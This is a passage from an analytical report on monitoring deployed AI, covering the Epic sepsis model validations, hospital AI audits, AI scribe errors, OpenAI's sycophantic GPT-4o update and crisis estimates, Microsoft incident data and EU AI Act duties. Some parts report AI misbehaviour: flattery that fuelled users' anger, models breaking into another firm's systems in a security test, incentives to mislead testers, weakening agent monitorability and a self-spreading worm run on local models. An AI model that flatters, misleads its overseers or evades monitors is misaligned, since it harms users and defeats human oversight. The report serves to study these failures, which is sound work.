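A law that did nothing more than require the bicycle firm to report dangerous answers would probably produce few reports. The firm is more like a nursing home than a large hospital. The person who has to report there has another job, may have written the faulty instruction and has little training in recognising the harm. DEVICENET suggests that even free training and a helpful contractor might not be enough for the smallest organisations.

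The hospital record does not show that every such duty must fail. Facilities had no binding detailed rules until July 1996, more than four years after the duty began, and for two decades after that they had little reason to expect an inspection. Manufacturers come under the same regulation, but the FDA inspects them and checks their complaint files. They submitted 71% of their reports within 30 days between September 2019 and December 2022, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*. That is far from full compliance, and the figure leaves out events they never reported, but manufacturers do report in large numbers. They also employ people to handle reporting, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to enforcement.

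It is also unclear whether support could replace a legal duty. A safety coordinator at a Boston hospital told GAO that busy facilities would not report problems consistently unless the law required it. Experience with medical devices favours a modest, enforced duty for small AI deployers. They would send reports of suspected serious harms and near misses, with the transcript, to one recipient that has the staff to investigate and reply.

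## Hospitals checking the AI they buy

Hospitals report few of their device problems, but some have tested the AI they bought and published the results. Hospitals are better placed to do this than most deployers because they keep records of what happened to each patient after the AI produced its output.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths, but doctors often can't be sure a patient is developing sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model to warn them. It calculates a risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital sets. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

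The University of Michigan's health system, Michigan Medicine, had a licence for the model. Epic told customers the model was highly accurate, but nobody independent had tested it, according to Healthcare Innovation. Karandeep Singh, a doctor who chaired the health system's machine learning committee, and 11 colleagues tested it on Michigan's records.

The resulting paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covers 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The researchers compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes, mainly using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC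 of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63 at Michigan.

In the study, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, according to NHLBI, a US government research institute. It would have alerted staff in 18% of all stays, or about 6,900. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case.

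Epic and Michigan got different results partly because they defined sepsis differently. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a doctor acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that definition by detecting the doctor's suspicion, but a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics doesn't need an alert. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that in a later test at Michigan, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, but 62% of the time with only the data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis.

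### Epic's reply and the new version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's argument that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms for ordinary ward staff. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

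The argument about the threshold is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts but raised the share of missed cases above 67%. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. The 183 patients are a better defence, since finding them was the purpose of the model. They were 7% of the sepsis cases, and finding each one would have meant alerts for about 38 patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many staff a hospital can spare to answer alerts.

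Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan paper came out, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis starts. It also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

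*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had trained it on its own data. To compare them, the researchers set each system's threshold at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold score that catches 60% of cases | Share of patients with alerts who had sepsis |
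|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUC was close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But the right threshold varied so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases, and probably far fewer. Staff would also still have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours.

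The results also slightly overstate the model's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour of care, before the result of a standard blood test was available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. So a developer that corrects a product may still need its customers to install the correction.

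### What the Michigan test required

Epic had developed the original model on 405,000 patient encounters. Michigan's researchers had fewer than a tenth as many, but they had better information about outcomes. Their records showed when each score appeared, when a doctor ordered antibiotics and when the patient's organs began to fail, so they could check whether a warning had come early enough to be useful.

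They also needed people who could turn those records into a fair test. The team of 12, which included doctors and nurses, had to decide what counted as sepsis, when each case began and which alerts came too late to count. Different choices would have produced a different AUC from the same patients.

Finally, they needed a large number of patients. With 2,552 cases, Michigan could be confident that the model caught between 31% and 35% of them. A small rural hospital with 600 admissions a year and the same rate of sepsis would have 42 cases. If the model caught 14 of them, the true share could be from about 21% to 48%. The hospital would need several years of data to know whether its model was as poor as Michigan's, and Epic might replace the model before then. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* notes that rural hospitals may also lack the analysts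 to adapt a model to their patients or maintain it.

### How many hospitals check their AI

In 2023, 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients. These figures come from a *Health Affairs* study of 2,425 hospitals by Paige Nong and colleagues, which the University of Minnesota summarised. Hospitals that had built their own models or had higher profit margins were more likely to run tests, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that relied on their record software's vendor, as Michigan did for its sepsis model, were less likely to.

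By 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, according to an analysis of the American Hospital Association's survey by ONC, the US government's office for health information technology. Of these hospitals, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% had tested for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after installing them. Fewer had done so for all or most of their models, with 71% testing for accuracy, 57% testing for bias, and 58% evaluating or monitoring after installation. The table shows how these lower figures varied between hospitals.

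| Type of hospital | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Whether a hospital belongs to a larger system seems to matter more than how many beds it has. The gap in monitoring between independent hospitals and those in a system is 24 percentage points, twice the gap between small and large hospitals. One likely reason is that a system can employ one team to check a model for all its hospitals, so a small member doesn't need its own statistician. But systems also tend to have more money, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

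The figures probably make monitoring look more thorough than it is. About half of the hospitals responded, usually through their head of IT, and 18% of those using predictive AI didn't know whether anyone monitored it after installation. A hospital could also truthfully report that it monitored its models if it had checked them once, a month after installing them. *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that almost all health systems now have a process for vetting AI before launch, but that deciding who checks a tool eighteen months later is harder.

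Hospitals can't assume that developers monitor the AI they sell. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health care tools had a plan for surveillance after release. Hospitals are under some outside pressure to do more themselves. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

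### What local checks cost

Few hospitals have published how much staff time their checks take. Nigam Shah of Stanford told KFF Health News that auditing two models there for fairness and reliability took 115 hours over eight to ten months. At that rate, auditing ten models every year would take about 575 hours, roughly a third of one person's working year, and the hospital would have to find someone with the right skills. AI agents could probably now do much of the statistical work, but they can't make up for a small hospital having too few patients to test a model on.

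Monitoring also takes more than an audit. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan et al., 2025) describes how Stanford now checks whether each system is running properly, remains accurate and still benefits patients or staff. Every monitoring plan names who must act when a measure changes and what they should do. The paper lists effort and cost among the obstacles for health systems with limited resources. Vanderbilt, another academic hospital, designed its own monitoring software after interviewing the staff who would use it, with dashboards and a page for each model (Vanderbilt University, 2025). A critical access hospital with fewer than 25 beds is unlikely to build its own.

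### Why written notes are harder to check

Many hospitals now use general-purpose models too. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI built into their patient-record software in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to have it within a year. Among hospitals that used predictive models but did not routinely monitor them or test them for accuracy or bias, 28% already had generative AI.

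One common use is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. These notes are harder to check than sepsis scores, which are single numbers that a computer can compare with patients' outcomes by the thousand. A note might contain fifty statements, any of which could be wrong, and it might leave out something important, such as an allergy. Later events don't show whether the whole note was right, so somebody has to compare it with the consultation or the patient's record.

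*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) gives another reason why checking is harder. Hospitals have traditionally monitored each model for one expected problem, a drop in accuracy as patients change. That makes less sense for a language model that wasn't trained on a particular group of patients and that staff use for dozens of purposes. The paper proposes monitoring the abilities that many tasks share. For example, a hospital that found a weakness in how a model summarises could then look for it in discharge letters and referrals.

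Official guidance on AI scribes relies mostly on the doctor to check each note before signing it, according to *Regulating the drafting fiction*. The paper argues that this safeguard is unstable because the models change and people tend to trust automated output.

### What doctors report and what audits find

The University of California, San Francisco, let doctors comment on an AI scribe's notes in the app. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed 50,123 consultations by 470 doctors. Only 467 consultations (0.93%) had a written comment. Of the doctors, 415 never wrote one, and one wrote 151. A cluster of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to come largely from a single specialist, so it is weak evidence that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at anything else.

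The comments were still useful as signals. The largest group of safety-related comments, 72 of 390, concerned medication errors such as wrong doses or misspelled drug names. But they can't show how often such errors occur, because a doctor who spots a mistake may correct it without commenting.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for errors without waiting for anyone to comment. They ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, and collected 565 notes. Repeated searches found 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important. Two AI models then tried to refute each of these, and 618 remained. At least one verified error appeared in 31.3% of the notes, often about allergies or medication. Some notes of telephone calls recorded a physical examination that could not have taken place.

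Some of the failures were invented names and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might not have produced. Without them, the failure rate was 24.8%. At that rate, about 12,400 of the San Francisco notes would have contained a failure, but the notes doctors commented on amounted to fewer than 4% of that number. The comparison is rough because the products and patients differed, but it suggests that doctors' comments miss most errors, much as voluntary reports miss most drug reactions.

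The audit's figure depends heavily on its method. The two AI models rejected almost 90% of the suspected errors they examined, and a panel that rejected fewer would have found many more faulty notes. A hospital comparing two scribes therefore needs to test both the same way, and a vendor's error rate means little unless the vendor explains how it counted errors.

### Monitoring at Stanford and Duke

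Stanford built its own system, ChatEHR, which lets staff ask a language model about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of monitoring it. For a fixed task, such as deciding whether a patient qualifies for a transfer, the team keeps a set of cases with clinician-approved answers and reruns them whenever the underlying model changes. This is a more thorough version of the bicycle firm's practice of asking its chatbot 30 questions after an update.

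That doesn't work when staff can ask anything. The team therefore sorted the logs to find the most common request, which was summaries, and sampled 10% of sessions from the first three months. Software split each summary into separate claims and compared them with the patient's record. On average, a summary had 0.73 claims with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Those averages don't show how many of the errors could have harmed someone. The method also misses omissions, because it checks only the claims a summary makes.

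Duke University's health system has a similar tool, Scout, which 2,635 people used for 80,465 tasks in 11 months. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that automated checks might well have missed. In April 2026, clinicians testing a task that drafted discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread doses written out in words and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write prescriptions could see the mistake.

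The clinicians found the error before the task went into clinical use. Duke's team told the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate a dose. They added this instruction first to that task and later to Scout's system prompt, where it protected every user. Other hospitals using the same model would benefit only if Duke told them about it.

Duke requires more evidence as more people use a saved task. A task for up to about five people must succeed more than 85% of the time on at least five patients' records, and one for up to about 20 people needs at least 30 test runs. Even 30 runs without a failure would rule out only faults that affect more than about one run in ten. Tasks available to everyone also need continuing automated checks. By August 2026, staff had saved 752 tasks, and two of them had completed this last stage of approval. Saved tasks made up 19% of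 use, and for nearly everything else the main check was the clinician reading the answer.

The median cost of running the model on a Scout task fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.09 in September. A few minutes of a doctor's time to check the answer costs many times that, so the cost of expert review will limit how much a hospital can monitor long before the price of the model does.

### Who can use the evidence

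Other deployers also have outcome data that developers lack, such as a bank's records of which borrowers repaid their loans. But the hospitals that have published findings from such data are mostly large academic ones. The Stanford paper alone has more than 50 authors.

*Beyond Time Saved* argues that the vendors of AI scribes should do the regular monitoring and publish the results, because they already collect the data and individual clinicians could not. A vendor can count how often doctors at hundreds of hospitals rewrite a note, and notice if that changes after an update. But it would miss an error that the doctor overlooked and that harmed the patient a week later. The hospital could find that case in its records, but according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, monitoring across organisations may be limited when data are not shared between them.

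The four-site sepsis study shows one way around this. As in Sentinel, each site analysed its own patients' records and shared only the results. A rural hospital with 42 sepsis cases a year could contribute to such a study, as long as its software stored each AI score with the patient's outcome. Radiologists have begun to pool results on their AI tools in a registry.

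## A developer watching its own service, the case of ChatGPT

OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT. It can search the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, but it rarely learns what they did afterwards. A hospital has the opposite problem, since it can find out what happened to its patients, but only to its own.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

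The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to write more responses like the ones that score well. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

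Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, said that it felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests before release measured it. OpenAI released the new version because of the good results, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

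A bigger trial would not have helped. The bicycle firm misses rare faults because it has too few conversations, but this fault was common. The A/B test measured how much users liked the model, and many people like flattery, so testing ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday and spent the weekend watching usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday the problem was clear. The company doesn't explain how much of the evidence came from its own monitoring rather than from complaints. Late Sunday night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

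The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI could correct ChatGPT for everyone at once because it runs the service itself. By contrast, more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's old sepsis model three years after the company released a better one.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for stopping a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try an update first, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. Neither of its two accounts includes an estimate of how many people acted on the model's bad advice.

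### Estimating how many users are in crisis

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week, which no other company could have measured. The numbers of people in the table are based on 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given earlier that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

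| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. In the suicide row, the share of messages includes both explicit and implicit signs, while the share of users counts only explicit ones.

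To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing each kind of sensitive conversation and how the model should respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI then measured how often such conversations occurred in ChatGPT's traffic. The announcement doesn't give error rates for the system that flagged them. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as methods improve, because small differences in measurement matter a great deal when these conversations are so rare.

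An invented example shows how much a classifier's errors can change the measured rate. Suppose 0.05% of users, or 400,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 4,000 of everyone else. It would flag 360,000 people correctly and about 200,000 wrongly, or 0.07% of users in total. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 instead, the total would rise to 0.095%, although nobody's health had changed. Analysts can correct for such errors by having experts check a sample, but only if the experts agree on what counts as a sign of psychosis or mania.

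The estimated 560,000 people showed possible signs of a crisis, whatever they had asked ChatGPT about. Windows Central wrongly described them as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. The estimates are closer to a measure of exposure, the number of people for whom a bad answer could be dangerous, than a measure of harm, since many of these people may have been ill before they used ChatGPT. To find out whether ChatGPT makes such illness more common, researchers would need a comparison group, like the patients on a placebo in the rofecoxib trial.

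That number has probably grown. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If the shares haven't changed, a billion users would include 700,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5, the model that had become ChatGPT's default, gave 65% fewer unsatisfactory responses in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide than the version released in August 2025. The reduction for emotional reliance was about 80%. The company did not publish the starting rates, so these percentages don't show how many people still got a bad answer. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 560,000 people each received one response a week, the first would leave 19,600 bad responses a week and the second 1,960.

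Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 responses also found improvements, with 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases. In OpenAI's automated tests, the share of good responses to hard mental health conversations rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI built those tests around cases that its models were getting wrong, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, so the 27% score doesn't measure how often ChatGPT had been responding well to people in crisis.

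A deployer could not have produced estimates like these for ChatGPT, because only OpenAI has the conversations. A typical deployer couldn't produce them for its own service either. Measuring a share of 0.07% to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, requires classifying about 550,000 users correctly. ChatGPT has more than a thousand times that many users in a week, but the bicycle firm, with perhaps 3,000 customers a month, would need 15 years to reach that number. It would also have to recruit clinicians, and OpenAI had more than 170. A companion app with millions of users could do something similar, but its results would describe only its own users.

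### How developers search conversations

Software does most of the reading. Sidhu and colleagues describe a system with several layers. Fast classifiers check messages and answers as they pass, and slower, more thorough programs examine whatever the classifiers flag. Other programs periodically search stored logs for failures that the real-time checks missed.

In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems during a security test, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, according to Matias and Zhang (2026) in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. Nobody had previously discovered or disclosed them. If a firm hadn't noticed its own incident, its routine monitoring had missed something that a deliberate search of past records could find.

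Developers can also study conversations without having anyone read them. A language model summarises each one and leaves out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only descriptions of groups above a minimum size. Anthropic introduced such a system, Clio, in 2024. OpenAI publishes aggregated figures on how people use ChatGPT under the name Signals, though its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers individual plans but not business customers. The minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare harms. For example, if the system drops groups of fewer than 50 people, analysts will not see a fault that has affected six.

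Somebody still has to read the worst cases. Spending five minutes on one conversation from each of the 560,000 people in the first row of the table would take almost 47,000 hours a week, the work of nearly 1,200 full-time staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was assigned to review.

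OpenAI has started to send some warnings to people who know the user. Its parental controls, introduced in September 2025, notify parents of safety concerns about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. However, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that found that the alert to parents had not arrived.

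Finally, OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about accounts they have banned for activities such as running scams or influence campaigns. The reports help other companies recognise the same methods. But they cover deliberate misuse, so a case like the tenant with the leaking boiler would not appear in them.

### How much automated monitors miss

The best figures on what monitors miss come from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, which produce text or images, with incidents in its other cloud services. It uses records from the company's incident database from June 2020 to February 2024.

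| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to contain an incident (in the study's own units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

"People" here includes Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers. The researchers say the share was high mainly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and because engineers had often adapted the monitors from ones built for other kinds of service. Monitoring has probably improved since 2024, so the 38.3% may be out of date.

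Of the serious incidents the researchers studied in detail, 49.8% were slow or failing services and 35.7% were failures to deploy a model or other resources. Software can detect a server that doesn't respond. The other 14.5% involved bad output, such as nonsense or a broken content filter, and users often had to report it because the service had returned an answer without signalling an error. None of the categories covers harm to a person.

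Incidents that people reported also took longer to resolve. Engineers passed 14.3% of them to another team, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors reported, partly because an automatic alert usually names the service that failed. A complaint from a customer of the bicycle firm would probably take even longer to reach the right person.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. More people now use models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and developers often have a second language model monitor an agent by reading its actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it when it does something undesirable. While testing new models before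 release, they tracked the properties that make this possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Those results come from tests of agents before release, so they don't show how many failures monitors now miss in ordinary use. They are still a bad sign for developer-centred monitoring, because a developer that can learn less from a model's own output will depend more on other people's evidence. Matias and Zhang make the related argument that reinforcement learning, which trains models using reward signals, gives them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimise the problem.

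### What a developer cannot see

Much of the harm happens after the conversation ends. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells of a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and later that she was depressed, but she gave the clearest warning to the chatbot. When an account goes inactive, OpenAI cannot easily tell whether its owner has died, recovered or switched to another app.

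OpenAI learns of some outcomes through the courts. By February 2026 a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and lawyers planned to file more. A lawsuit resembles a spontaneous report that arrives very late, and only when somebody has found the conversation and connected it with the harm. OpenAI replies that such cases are complex and that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances, which is also true of many reports about drugs.

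Another gap is that OpenAI's mental health estimates cover people who use ChatGPT, but not those who use the same model in another company's app. If the developer has agreed not to retain a business customer's data, it may still be able to screen messages as they pass through, but it can't search them later.

When a customer reaches a model through another company's cloud, the host may hold the best records. Chen and colleagues studied incidents in services built on models from OpenAI and others, using a database that belonged to Microsoft. A developer that wants to know about such failures may have to ask its host, which can also be its competitor.

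A developer has the least information when people run an open-weight model on their own machines. According to Matias and Zhang, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. None of this activity would pass through the developer's classifiers. If the bicycle firm ran its chatbot this way, only the firm would have logs, and the developer would learn about the swollen batteries only if the firm reported them. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain.

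### The developer's interest in the result

A developer that monitors its own product decides what to look for, how to count it and whether to publish the results. It also has money at stake. Evidence that ChatGPT harms people could help the plaintiffs in California. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety in June 2026, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

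The April update shows a less obvious conflict. Testers had doubts about the model, but OpenAI also had evidence that users liked it, which a company that needs customers hopes to find. Nobody had to act in bad faith for OpenAI to give the evidence from users more weight.

OpenAI can point to its disclosures, including its admission that it overruled its testers and its release of mental health estimates that were bound to produce alarming headlines. It had clinicians grade the model's responses, and it developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed experts and opened it for others to use. The company has also said it will keep improving its technology whatever happens in court.

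This is better than silence, but outsiders still can't check the most important numbers. Only OpenAI can count again how many of its users show signs of psychosis, whereas anyone can rerun an open benchmark on a model. For medical devices, by contrast, the FDA inspects manufacturers' complaint files. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest in incident reporting, and for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

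### The privacy cost

The conversations most important for safety are often the ones users least want strangers to read. In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the prompts contained sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the duty to inform users falls on the company collecting the data.

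OpenAI says contractors see anonymised conversations but acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). Even without a name, someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and a recent divorce may be easy to identify. The contractors were evaluating models, not looking for people in danger, but a user who dislikes having their conversations read may not care about the difference.

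Privacy also limits who else could do the monitoring. OpenAI could give independent researchers the conversations to verify its mental health estimates, but then more strangers would read them. To reduce the intrusion, researchers could write the analysis and OpenAI could run it on its own computers and return only totals, as insurers do for Sentinel. Somebody would still have to check a sample of transcripts to learn how often the classifier was wrong.

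Monitoring could drive away the people it is meant to protect. Some users tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. If they come to expect that someone will read their conversations, they may stop confiding in it or switch to a model on their own computer, where no developer can see that they are in trouble.

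## How EU and US law divides the duty

The EU's AI Act divides monitoring between the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. In the United States, laws in California, New York and Illinois require only the developers of the most advanced models to report incidents, and only extreme ones. These EU and US rules mostly don't apply to a customer-service chatbot such as the bicycle firm's.

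### Who does what under the EU AI Act

An AI system is high-risk if its purpose is on the EU AI Act's list or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* summarises the list, which covers uses in employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and a few other areas. The Act separately classifies the most capable general-purpose models as models "with systemic risk".

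| Who | What they must do | Whom they must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use (Article 72); investigate serious incidents and correct the cause (Article 73) | The national market surveillance authority, within 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Watch how it operates, following the provider's instructions (Article 26(5)) | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority |
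| Developer of a model with systemic risk | Track and document serious incidents and possible corrections (Article 55) | The AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay" |

An incident is serious only if an AI system has directly or indirectly led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so near misses don't count.

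The reporting deadlines in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* depend on the harm. A provider has 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of people's rights under EU law, 10 days for a death and 15 days for anything else. Within those limits, it must report as soon as it finds a probable link between its system and the harm, though it can send an incomplete report first. While investigating, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Otherwise it could replace the faulty version before investigators had a chance to test it.

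Suppose an eight-person recruitment agency uses a high-risk tool to sort CVs. Once the rules apply, the agency must watch how the tool performs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it discovers that the tool has been rejecting people because of their ethnicity, that is probably a serious incident, and the agency must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. The provider must report and investigate the incident and correct the fault. If the agency can't reach the provider, it must report the incident itself.

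The agency might never discover the problem. If the tool passes 30% of white applicants and 20% of equally qualified black applicants, an agency with 100 applicants in each group would find a statistically significant gap only a little over a third of the time. A provider with 50 such customers would have 5,000 applicants in each group and would almost certainly detect it. Article 72 requires the provider to gather performance data systematically, including from deployers, so each provider in effect pools the data on its own product. National authorities must also notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission receives reports about different products.

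Privacy rules complicate the pooling. Amendments the EU adopted in July 2026 let providers and deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. One condition is that no other party receives the data, so the agency couldn't use this rule to send its applicants' ethnicity to the provider. The agency could instead run the provider's analysis on its own computers and return only totals, as insurers do for Sentinel.

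A provider may also need help from its suppliers. If the CV tool runs on a rented model, the Act requires the provider and the model's developer to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. The amendments made breaches of this rule punishable by a fine. A deployer that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then share documentation and known failure modes, unless it has clearly prohibited that use. A recruitment agency that sorts CVs with a general chatbot could therefore take on the heaviest duties in the Act with no right to the supplier's help.

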